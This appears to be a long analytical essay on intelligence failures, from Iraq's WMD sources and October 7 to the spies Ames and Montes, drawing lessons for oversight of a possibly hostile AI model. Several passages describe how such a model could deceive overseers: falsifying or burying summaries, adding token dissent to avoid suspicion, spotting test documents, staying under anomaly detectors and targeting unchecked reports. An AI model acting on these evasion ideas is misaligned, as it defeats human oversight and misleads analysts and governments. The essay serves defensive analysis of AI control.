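The reports about African uranium also had a common origin. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to supply Iraq with up to 500 tons of uranium. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of the agreement. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers about the deal. INR soon warned that they might be fakes, but the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months. Meanwhile, they kept answering officials' questions about the uranium without mentioning INR's doubts. President Bush referred to the uranium in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, citing the British government.

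When the International Atomic Energy Agency received the papers, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three original reports derived from the same forgeries, and withdrew the reports. The three reports therefore did not corroborate one another. The British government said that its own claim rested on other intelligence, and Butler judged that claim well-founded, so the forgeries do not settle whether Iraq ever asked for uranium.

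Intelligence officers call this circular reporting: one source reaches analysts by several routes, and they count it as several sources. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much damage this can do:

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst first gives a claim a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then receives three reports, each with a ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds become ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If all three come from one person, only the first counts, because he would have repeated himself whether or not the claim was true. The second and third reports each have a ratio of 1, so the odds become ¼ × 4, or even, a probability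 of 50 per cent.

Usually the analyst doesn't know which case applies. The next table assumes that a source makes the claim 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent when it is false.

| Chance that the three reports share one source | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a one-in-ten suspicion of a shared source removes 11 percentage points.

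Something similar happened with Curveball on a larger scale. At a meeting in 2001, several countries' intelligence services judged the core of his reporting reliable, but they were all assessing the same man's reports, and only his German handlers are known to have had regular access to him. In the spring of 2003, soldiers in Iraq found two suspicious trailers. Curveball looked at photographs and said he recognised some of the components, and in May a CIA paper cited the trailers as evidence of a biological weapons programme. The trailers appeared to support Curveball's reports, but their identification was itself based partly on his word. They had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

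Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected judgments about chemical weapons, which he knew nothing about. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too. The inquiries call this "layering", meaning that analysts base one judgment on another uncertain one and stop accounting for the uncertainty.

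In another case, the common factor was how often satellites photographed the sites. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, but the analysts did not know how large the increase was. They saw more trucks at ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. Much of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from the additional photographs.

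Double counting was only part of the failure. The WMD Commission thought the analysts' assumptions about Iraq mattered more than any source, and the arithmetic supports this. An analyst who starts out 80 per cent sure needs only one of the reports in the example to reach 94 per cent. Discovering that three sources were really one would have made little difference to people who were already that sure.

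### What changed afterwards

Most of the reforms were attempts to let readers see where a report had come from:

- From September 2004 the CIA gave analysts fuller descriptions of its sources, partly so that they could tell one source reporting three times from three sources reporting once.
- The Defense HUMINT Service began reissuing a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached.
- Before an estimate appears, each agency that collected the underlying reports must review its sources and confirm that they are reliable. A new senior official oversees these checks.
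- Congress required the agencies to carry out alternative analysis, in which someone tests a different explanation of the evidence.
- Two directives of 2007 made analysts cite their sources, describe how good they are, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.

These measures would probably have caught the fabricator whose discredited report was used again, and might have caught the Niger papers. It is less clear that they would have stopped Curveball, because the CIA's biological weapons analysts heard about the hangover, the disappearances and the wall, and still believed him. The WMD Commission itself made this point about its call for more information sharing.

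### When a model has read everything first

The 2007 rules assume that people read the reports. If an AI model translates the intercepted calls, summarises the informants' reports and ranks them on the screen, an analyst can accurately cite three separate sources that all came through the model. One fault in the model could then change all three reports at once, so an analyst applying Bayes' rule would have to count the model as a source too.

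The same figures can be applied to a case in which three independent informants confirm a claim, but the analyst reads only the model's summaries. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is hostile and would report three confirmations whatever the informants had written, the probability that the claim is true falls from 94 to 82 per cent. With ten confirmations out of ten, it falls to 61 per cent, because ten honest informants would rarely all agree, and unanimity begins to suggest that the model invented the confirmations. A competent hostile model would presumably include one or two dissenting reports to avoid this suspicion.

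In the Senate inquiry, a biological weapons analyst at INR considered what would remain without Curveball's reports. He concluded that one could "only honestly say" that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components for it. Officials could find it useful to do the same with a model, by asking how much of an assessment would remain without everything the model had translated, summarised or ranked. If all of an agency's intelligence goes through a model first, there may be nothing left.

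Curveball is also an imperfect comparison for a hostile AI, because he was one input among many and had no influence over the others. He couldn't remove the wall from the satellite picture, alter his travel records or coach his former supervisors in Baghdad, who told investigators after the war that he had lost his job in 1995. The picture, the records and the supervisors all helped to expose him. A model that handles pictures, records and interviews could mislead people without inventing a germ laboratory. It could control which doubts they saw by leaving out the wall, mistranslating the supervisors and ranking the specialist's email below a hundred others.

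In other ways a model is easier to check than Curveball was. The CIA waited four years to question him. An agency can compare a model's summary with the original report the same day, run the model again, or give the report to a human translator. The agency can also include test documents for which it already has the right answers, although a hostile model might recognise a test.

Random checks of summaries, like accuracy tests, would probably miss a model that lies only once. It would make more sense to trace a conclusion back to the few reports it depends on and have a person read those in full and in the original language. If the CIA had done the equivalent in 2002, it would have insisted on meeting Curveball.

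That would still not reveal a report the model had buried. The officer who argued against Curveball in December 2002 knew about the German's warning because her boss told her about it when he came back from lunch.

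## What the inquiries into surprise attacks found about missed warnings

The Iraq inquiries examined a danger that analysts believed in but did not exist. A government facing a hostile AI might well make the opposite mistake and miss a real danger, and the best evidence about that mistake comes from surprise attacks. Investigators and historians have studied four in great detail: Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Each time, somebody working for the victim's government had good evidence beforehand.

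### Pearl Harbor, 1973 and 2001

In 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into zones and report which ships were in each. Officials in Washington had a translation by October but never sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. They expected Japan to attack in South-East Asia, while the army's commander in Hawaii worried about saboteurs and parked his aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them. On the morning of 7 December, a radar crew detected the Japanese planes almost an hour before they arrived. A lieutenant told the crew not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers from California. Washington's last warning went by commercial telegram and reached the army's headquarters after the attack.

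The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the standard account in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around them. The Honolulu request looks like an obvious signal in hindsight, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, such as Manila and Panama. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had plenty of relevant evidence but far too much irrelevant evidence. Congress created the CIA in 1947 partly so that one agency would see all the evidence.

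Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 after massing their armies in plain view. Israeli military intelligence was committed to the belief, later called "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could reach Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. It explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, recall that a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports in the days before the attack arguing that the exercise was a cover for an assault. His superior did not pass them on. Israel had also mobilised that spring, at great expense, for a war that didn't come. The head of military intelligence had predicted that there would be no war, so his colleagues trusted him more in October. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph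 has since argued that Israel's leaders were reassured by the silence of secret listening devices in Egypt, unaware that the intelligence chief had mostly left them switched off.

The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, wanted more than one body to assess the danger of war, so the government built up research staffs in the Mossad and the foreign ministry. The Americans had responded to Pearl Harbor by bringing the evidence together. The two reforms are compatible, because several teams can judge the same evidence separately. But Jones and Pinfold find that military intelligence still dominated Israeli assessments half a century later, after rivalry between agencies had blocked further reforms.

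Before the attacks of September 2001, the CIA knew that an al-Qaeda member had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. By then an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned his headquarters about extremists at American flying schools, and agents in Minneapolis had arrested a suspicious student pilot. Nobody put these reports together. Most officials expected al-Qaeda to strike abroad, as it had before. The 9/11 Commission (2004) said the most important failure was one of imagination, but it also described a gap in responsibility. Foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas and domestic agencies for terrorists already settled in the United States, so "No one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets." Congress responded by creating a director of national intelligence and a centre where agencies would pool their intelligence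 on terrorism.

### The plan in Israel's files

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence in about 30 places. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The public record of what went wrong comes mainly from the Israeli military investigating itself. It published its main findings in February 2025, and a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of its inquiries that November. None of these investigators had authority over politicians. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and critics of the government feared that evidence was disappearing, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

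Israel had a copy of the plan, which its officers called "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, intelligence officers found a first, conceptual version in 2018 and told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about it. Jones and Pinfold, writing in 2025, had seen no evidence that political leaders knew. A more detailed version followed in May 2022 and described a much larger assault than Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, had prepared for. The command's worst case was several dozen attackers at six to eight points.

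Most senior officers thought the document described the force that Hamas hoped to build one day. The military's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and changed nothing. Some of the officers who read the 2022 version did not know about the 2018 one, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on the idea for years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, had run both military intelligence and Southern Command, but he says he first heard of the plan after the attack.

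Witnesses told a panel led by another retired general, Roni Numa, that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence, one of whom they called "V," had insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. Some of these warnings came up again in the weeks before the attack. The New York Times reported in 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, had compared a Hamas exercise that July with the plan and found a close match. A colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary.

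Young conscripts who watched Gaza through cameras had noticed the training too. One lookout, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about it, according to Jones and Pinfold. Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed such reports as alarmist. Jones and Pinfold think prejudice against young women may have played a part, but they warn against giving this too much weight, since officers had also dismissed the plan itself. An inquiry described by Israel National News found that the lookouts' reports reached the division's commanders, who did not see the activity as preparation for an attack. The commanders' beliefs were to blame, rather than any failure to pass on the reports.

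Before the October 7 attack, the Israeli military believed that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting Israel. The military's summary, quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), says Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception". In one example relayed by The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, Hamas commanders used channels they knew Israel was tapping to say they did not want war. The interception equipment worked, and the analysts had no reason to doubt the recordings, which were genuine.

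Turgeman's committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. That is probably right about Hamas's plan, but it gives the intelligence collectors slightly too much credit. Unit 8200 concentrated on Hamas's leaders and had a deliberate policy of not actively tracking its lower ranks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel learned only during the war, from captured papers and prisoners, that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023.

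### The night before

From the evening of 5 October, Hamas operatives gradually switched on 45 Israeli SIM cards. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told other agencies at 3:03 on the morning of the attack that this and other signs could point to "Hamas offensive activity". But Shin Bet officers discounted the cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before.

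That comparison may have misled the officers. The earlier pattern dated from October 2022, one of the three occasions on which Hamas had nearly invaded. If the earlier cards were part of that planned invasion, the officers treated an attack that Hamas called off as normal behaviour. Nobody has publicly established the link, but it would explain why the two patterns looked so alike.

Some of the evidence was falsely reassuring. Israeli intelligence had developed a list of signs that would precede a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force. It assumed that the attackers would go into tunnels near the fence, where their phones would lose their signal. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that when a colonel asked that night, the agencies monitoring these phones told him that they were still in range. The Nukhba came over the ground. (This is hard to square with the finding that Unit 8200 did not track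 the lower ranks, so the monitoring may have covered only some of them.)

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each sign separately, and that few people saw them all. Officers withheld the signs from soldiers at the border to protect intelligence sources. Nobody briefed the commander of the air force. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that his staff had passed their own observations to military intelligence, which sent nothing back. The generals decided not to raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division over the holiday. The military's investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert, and that the army could have prepared without exposing its sources.

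### What happened to the fence

Israel had spent a billion dollars upgrading the fence by 2021. It had cameras, radar and tower-mounted machine guns that soldiers fired remotely from operations rooms. Few soldiers guarded the border itself, partly because commanders trusted this equipment and partly because they had sent troops to the West Bank.

PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, made with The Washington Post, describes what Hamas called its "blinding plan". As rockets drove soldiers into shelters at about 6:30 am, drones dropped explosives on the towers and snipers shot at the cameras. A lookout at the Kissufim base said her team eventually could no longer see the border. The Middle East Institute points out that the gun design meant to keep soldiers out of danger also let the attackers destroy the guns from a distance.

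Dany Tirza, the former head of the military's fence administration, told PBS that the whole area depended on one control system and that Hamas cut it. Helicopters arrived but could not fire, because their crews relied on someone on the ground to tell them which people were Israeli. In Tirza's account, the control system was therefore a single point of failure for both the fence and the aircraft. Hamas did not need a cyberattack to disable it, and the army denied that there had been one.

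The damage to the surveillance system was uneven. PBS could not tell from the videos how badly the explosives had damaged the towers, and some equipment was already broken. PBS counted three of seven surveillance balloons out of service, while the military's inquiry counted two of five. At Nahal Oz, a base a few hundred yards from Gaza, lookouts reported the first attackers at 6:31 and the first explosion at the fence two minutes later. At 6:42 their commander, Captain Shir Eilat, gave all forces a full account of where the enemy was, but only one sentry was guarding the base. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that 53 soldiers died there, 16 of them lookouts.

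Hamas attacked the Gaza Division's headquarters at the same time, and the division collapsed for several hours. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) reports that this also impaired decisions at Southern Command and the General Staff, which did not clearly know what was happening. Many residents waited most of the day for the army, although one of the strongest forces in the region was within a few hours' drive. Much of the early resistance came from people who did not wait for orders. In Kibbutz Erez, eight members of the local security team held off 20 to 30 attackers for three hours. Turgeman's committee praised officers who drove to the border on their own initiative.

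### Are such failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence of an attack is nearly always ambiguous, leaders interpret it through beliefs they have good reasons to hold, and every remedy creates new problems. If analysts warn more often, leaders stop listening. If agencies pool their secrets, more people can leak them. Assigned dissent turns into a ritual. Similarly, Israeli red teams in September 2023 largely endorsed the prevailing view of Hamas. Betts recommended modest improvements and a "tolerance for disaster".

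Some arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 3,000, or about once in eight years, and a warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks.

| Chance of a false alarm on a quiet night | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 23% |

About three in four alarms from even the best of these systems are false, so an officer who explains away every alarm will usually be right and may be promoted for it.

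But an alarm can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. If an alert uses resources worth C and being unprepared adds L to the losses from an attack, the alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds C/L. If L is a thousand times C, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and every alarm in the table passes it. Waking several hundred soldiers before dawn takes few resources compared with mobilising a nation's reserves, as Israel did in the spring of 1973. Betts's argument is therefore strongest against large responses, and against small ones that people repeat until they stop taking them seriously.

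Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, replied in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that scholars had drawn their conclusions from failures alone. He compared those failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to stop and found that general warnings of danger rarely made the difference. Success required precise, tactical warning and a leader receptive to it. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. They had Midway report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers, and his carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet.

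Dahl's account fits 2023 fairly well. Jericho Wall was precise about the method but gave no date, and the SIM cards suggested a date but no method. Few people had both, and the most senior of them were not receptive. But "receptive" can come to mean only "acted on the warning", and then the theory can explain any outcome afterwards but predict none. To be useful, it needs a way to measure receptivity in advance, such as how leaders respond to unwelcome reports in quiet periods. By that measure Israel has not improved much. In August 2026 the October Council, which speaks for bereaved families and survivors, reported that military personnel still fear raising warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). The Council campaigns for a state inquiry, so it has a reason to emphasise bad news.

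### A warning that was right

American intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine months in advance. In November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to warn the Kremlin, and White House staff began planning their response. In December officials told reporters that Russia could use up to 175,000 troops. In the following weeks the American and British governments published intelligence about pretexts Russia might stage. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian forces crossed the border six days later.

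Both of Dahl's conditions held in Washington, but not everywhere. French and German officials doubted the warning, partly because they remembered Iraq, and Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the invasion began. American officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, and their warning didn't prevent the war, but it gave Ukraine time to move aircraft and air defences, and its allies time to prepare sanctions.

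This success came under unusually good conditions. The United States had studied the Russian army for three-quarters of a century. The invasion force was too large to hide, and anybody who doubted the government could look at commercial satellite pictures of it. A state facing a hostile AI would have few of these advantages.

### When nobody is watching for the attacker

Officials notice an attack more easily if someone collects information about the attacker, someone is responsible for interpreting it, and the attacker's past behaviour provides a baseline for noticing changes. No single agency was responsible for detecting al-Qaeda's plot. Israel had analysts assigned to Hamas, but much of its collection effort went into the group's rockets, and no one had ever seen Hamas attempt an invasion. An attack by a known enemy can therefore be nearly as hard to recognise as one by a new enemy if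 the method is new.

A hostile AI could receive none of the three forms of attention. Spy satellites and intercepts mostly cover foreign governments and armed groups, whereas a hostile model might run on a domestic company's servers or inside the government's own software. Its activity might look like a technical fault to the IT department, an intrusion to the cyber agency and a training problem to the developer, and most governments lack a plan that assigns responsibility for it. A baseline for normal behaviour is also hard to establish when the developer replaces the model every few months, because an odd change may just be a result of the update.

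The 9/11 Commission thought that governments already knew how to approach this sort of problem. Since Pearl Harbor, American warning specialists had worked out ways an enemy might attack, listed the signs that would precede each one, collected information on those signs and prepared defences. The Commission concluded that these methods had not failed against al-Qaeda, because nobody had really tried them. The Institute for Security and Technology's proposal to use warning methods against loss of control of AI would at least avoid that omission. The risk, as the Nukhba's phones illustrate, is that a list of signs directs attention to the attack its compilers imagined, and when the signs are absent, people can feel safer than they would with no list.

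### Would AI trained on the past help?

Software could have fixed some of what went wrong in 2023. A program with access to every compartment could have connected the 2018 plan with the 2022 plan, the exercise in July and the SIM cards, and shown them to a general together. Holidays and fear of a colonel would not have stopped it. But officers protecting sources would have had good reason to worry about such access, because an enemy who compromised the program could read every compartment.

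A model trained on ten years of border reports that contain no invasion can score perfectly on them by always predicting that there won't be one. If analysts label the training data, the model also learns their mistakes, and they would probably have labelled the SIM cards of October 2022 as harmless.

Looking for anomalies does not require past examples, but a patient adversary can move the baseline. Suppose a detector flags any month in which activity is 50 per cent above the average of the previous three. An adversary who increases activity by 10 per cent a month stays about 21 per cent above that average and never triggers an alarm, even though its activity more than triples in a year and grows almost tenfold in two. People make the same mistake. Egypt's repeated exercises in 1973 made the final one look routine, and violent protests along the Gaza fence in the summer of 2023 gave Hamas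 cover for placing explosives there. A detector with a fixed baseline would catch the gradual increase, but it would also raise more false alarms as ordinary life changes.

Language models could also help analysts imagine attacks, since they can write a thousand attack plans in an afternoon. But more plans might not have changed the minds of the Israeli officers, who had the actual plan and thought it unrealistic. Models that have learned from the same writing as the analysts may also rank the plans by plausibility much as the analysts would.

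The Israeli investigators were more worried about the human expertise that technology had replaced. The February 2025 summary identified a decline in deep familiarity with Hamas's language, culture and religion. The Center for Israel Education lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the findings, but not as one of the three it traces back to the Agranat Commission. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) also criticises confidence in technology over cultural understanding. Numa said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find serious people in the units who had believed that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists (Israel National News, *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, 2026). Today's models translate and interpret Arabic much better than the software those units had, so agencies are now more tempted to do without specialists. An agency that does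 so may have nobody who can tell when a fluent, plausible translation is wrong.

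## What espionage cases show about trusted insiders

Hamas had to deceive Israel's analysts from outside. An insider is a person or AI model whose authorised access gives it the means to do harm. It can read the analysts' files, learn what they doubt and sometimes write their conclusions. Three American cases are unusually well documented because Congress pressed for an inquiry into each. Most of the dates and sums here come from the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), which compares its main subject, Ana Montes, with the other two.

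| | Aldrich Ames | Robert Hanssen | Ana Montes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | CIA | FBI | Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) |
| Spied for | Soviet Union, then Russia | Soviet Union, then Russia | Cuba |
| Active | 1985–94 | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | 1985–2001 |
| Access | Names of the CIA's Soviet agents | FBI operations against Soviet spies | Intelligence on Central America and Cuba |
| Payment | Up to $2.5 million | More than $600,000 | Nothing comparable |
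| Exposed by | Bank deposits | A file bought from a Russian | Intercepted Cuban messages |

Ames was in debt when he approached the Soviet embassy in April 1985. He worked on counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division, so he knew which agents were spying for the United States in Moscow. That year he betrayed ten of them, and at least nine died as a result, according to CIA figures that Risen reports in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*.

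The CIA soon saw that its agents were disappearing. It first blamed a former officer who had defected, then considered whether its Moscow station had been bugged or its codes broken. The KGB encouraged the confusion. In 1987 one of its officers offered to sell the CIA an explanation, and his forged documents credited the arrests to good surveillance and luck.

Ames was careless. The CIA's inspector general found that he had left classified files on a subway train, carried secret papers out in shopping bags and walked openly into the Soviet embassy. A draft of the inspector general's report, described in Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says*, criticised officials who did not follow up information about his lavish spending in 1990. It also criticised the examiners who passed him on lie detector tests in 1986 and 1991 despite signs that he was lying about money. In 1992 investigators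 finally compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. When the FBI arrested him in February 1994, he had worked for the CIA for 31 years, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

Hanssen was more careful and never told the Russians his name. He searched the FBI's computer system to see whether anyone was investigating him. His superiors once asked him to study who might be betraying the bureau's sources, which meant looking for himself. Convinced that the traitor worked at the CIA, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent officer there. In 2000 it bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer, expecting it to incriminate the CIA officer, but the voice on an enclosed tape was Hanssen's.

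The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General later made 21 recommendations for improving the FBI's security. Congress told the Pentagon's inspectors to model their review of Montes on the Hanssen inquiry, but the inspectors never got to read the inquiry's classified report, despite repeated requests.

### The analyst who worked for Cuba

Ames and Hanssen mainly stole secrets. Montes also wrote the analysis that her readers relied on, so she is the closest human parallel to an AI model that drafts assessments.

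Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984 through a fellow student at Johns Hopkins University who had heard her condemn American policy in Nicaragua. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in September 1985 and moved to Cuban affairs in 1993. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General describes her as the Pentagon's top Cuba analyst, and arguably the top one in any American agency. George Tenet, then the deputy director of central intelligence, gave her a certificate of distinction.

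She made it a rule never to take classified papers out of the building. She memorised what she read and passed it on to handlers she met every two or three weeks, usually at restaurants near a Metro station. She assumed that the agency could trace her computer searches, so she looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her job. She also tried hard to write only what the available intelligence supported, so an editor who checked her sources would probably have found nothing wrong.

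Vetting also failed to catch her. Investigators cleared her in 1980, 1986 and 1991, and she later passed a polygraph. In 1991 she admitted that she had misreported something about her past when she applied. A reviewer remarked on her tendency to "twist the truth" but renewed her clearance. The next year she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, received it and photographed it for the Cubans. In 1996 a colleague raised concerns about her, but a security review found too little to justify an investigation.

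It is hard to say how far Ana Montes slanted her work for Cuba. She contributed to a 1998 Pentagon assessment that Cuba's armed forces posed no significant threat to the United States. After her arrest, some critics dismissed it as Cuban propaganda. But Cuba's forces had shrunk after Soviet aid ended, and other agencies had agreed with the assessment. Its conclusion was probably right, though it was also the one Havana wanted. Unlike a theft of documents, the discovery that a trusted analyst was a spy casts doubt on an agency's own judgments, because everything she wrote becomes suspect, including what was true.

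The United States eventually learned from intercepted Cuban messages that Cuba had an agent in Washington. One clue was that the agent had visited the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in 1996. A DIA investigator searched the travel records and found Montes, whom he had interviewed that year after her colleague's complaint. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001.

In all three cases, the evidence that exposed the spy came from money or from contact with a foreign service, not from anyone noticing something wrong with the spy's work. These are only the spies who were caught, so the typical insider spy may be harder to find. A Pentagon counterintelligence official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

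### When the enemy runs the sources

A state can survive one corrupt analyst if its other sources are honest. Sometimes the enemy controls those as well.

During the Second World War, the British security service MI5 caught nearly every German agent in Britain and turned many of them into double agents. The Twenty Committee, which oversaw this "Double-Cross" system, decided what the double agents would report. Most of it was true, because the Germans would soon have stopped trusting agents who sent only lies. Britain could also read coded German messages, which showed whether Berlin believed the reports and whether any agents remained outside MI5's control.

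Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, was one of the most successful double agents. He invented 27 sub-agents, so what looked to the Germans like a large spy ring was one man and his MI5 case officer. Early on 6 June 1944 he sent a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, too late for the Germans to use. This made him look well informed, and three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks. Historians disagree about how much Garbo contributed to that decision, but Germany trusted him enough to award him the Iron Cross.

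German officers could have compared his reports with those of other agents and found that they agreed, because the Twenty Committee coordinated them. Sources outside this network, such as aerial photographs of southern England, offered a better check, but Allied fighters made the photographs difficult to get.

Cuba did something similar against American intelligence. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, it ran a highly effective double-agent programme from 1978 until 1987, when a Cuban intelligence officer defected and exposed it. Later accounts put the number of false agents at several dozen, some of whom had passed polygraphs.

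In a third case, Ames told the KGB who the CIA's agents were and how the agency tested them, so Moscow could pass selected material through agents it controlled. In October 1995 the CIA's inspector general found that the agency had forwarded such material without warning its readers, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that some had reached President George H. W. Bush and President-elect Clinton. In his *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, CIA director Deutch (1995) called the failure to inform readers the most troubling finding.

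That December, according to Risen, he said the CIA had sent out 35 reports without properly disclosing that they came from Soviet double agents, and another 60 from agents it had some reason to suspect. By his count, three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate committee, had put the number that reached presidents at 11.

Officials also disagreed about the damage. Specter said the reports had exaggerated Soviet military strength and might have led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars on weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely on a spy's word. Preliminary studies by the State and Defense departments found that the reports had played no significant role in any decision, though the departments were assessing their own decisions. Risen quotes Deutch as saying that the effect on weapons programmes was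 sometimes negligible and sometimes "measurable, but only on the margin". Deutch also acknowledged that the reports had helped to frame the debate, and a search for altered decisions would tend to miss that kind of influence.

Some CIA officers already suspected the sources, which is the most worrying fact for the question of hostile AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee dates their suspicions to 1986. Time's *The CIA* (1995) reports that officials discovered the ruse in 1991 but kept sending the reports to the White House and the Pentagon. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on a double agent's material if they labelled it. Some officers apparently thought they could separate truth from lies themselves, and feared that a label would make readers ignore valuable intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The CIA*, three former directors protested that they could not have known.

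Officials who came to doubt an AI model might behave the same way. If the model produced most of an agency's reports and readers kept asking for more, the people running it would have good reasons to keep quiet until they were certain. Deutch's remedy was an independent review of sensitive reports, managed outside the office that collected them.

An enemy that controls sources gains even more if it also has an insider among the people who read the reports. Suppose officials can check 30 reports in every 100. A deceiver who falsifies one report at random has a 30 per cent chance of choosing one they can check, but a deceiver who knows which reports those are can avoid them. Ames gave Moscow this kind of knowledge, and Montes gave it to Havana. The official damage assessment, quoted in *Cuban Spy Damage*, says she told the Cubans about gaps in American knowledge and "served as a feedback loop".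 An AI model that summarises incoming reports and helps to draft the conclusions could both falsify reports and identify which ones officials can check, without having to meet a handler.

### Does a model count as an insider?

In a June 2026 memo for Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models already fit the American government's definition of an insider threat. The definition covers harm done with authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly". Models on classified networks have that access, and models have acted against their instructions in experiments and some incidents. Because the definition includes unwitting harm, it can apply whether or not a model can intend anything.

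Most existing rules refer only to people, so an office that would report a colleague for collecting files unrelated to his work may have no procedure for reporting a model that does the same. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and restrict it so that it cannot do much harm even if the tests and monitoring miss something. They also want agencies to define in advance what conduct would lead them to revoke a model's access.

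They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. This goes too far, and they acknowledge that misconduct in artificial tests does not prove that a model will misbehave at work. But the insider label is useful because it directs attention to how a model behaves after it gets access. Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he began to spy, so no check at hiring could have caught him. Supply-chain rules, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic, focus mainly on the company that sells the model.

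### Bad work, sleepers and secret loyalties

A model could betray its users in several ways, and each has a rough human equivalent. A model that commits sabotage, in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, resembles an employee who does bad work, which managers can measure. A model with a backdoor resembles a sleeper agent, who behaves normally until a signal arrives. A model with a secret loyalty looks for chances to help one party without needing a signal, and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. It resembles Montes, who insisted that she, not the Cubans, decided how she would help them.

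Banerjee and Aarne also describe a cruder kind of subversion, in which a model has a consistent political slant, such as favouring China's ruling party on every subject. Evaluators can find the slant by asking enough political questions, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer is. A secret loyalty is much harder to find because the model can give neutral answers whenever nothing is at stake.

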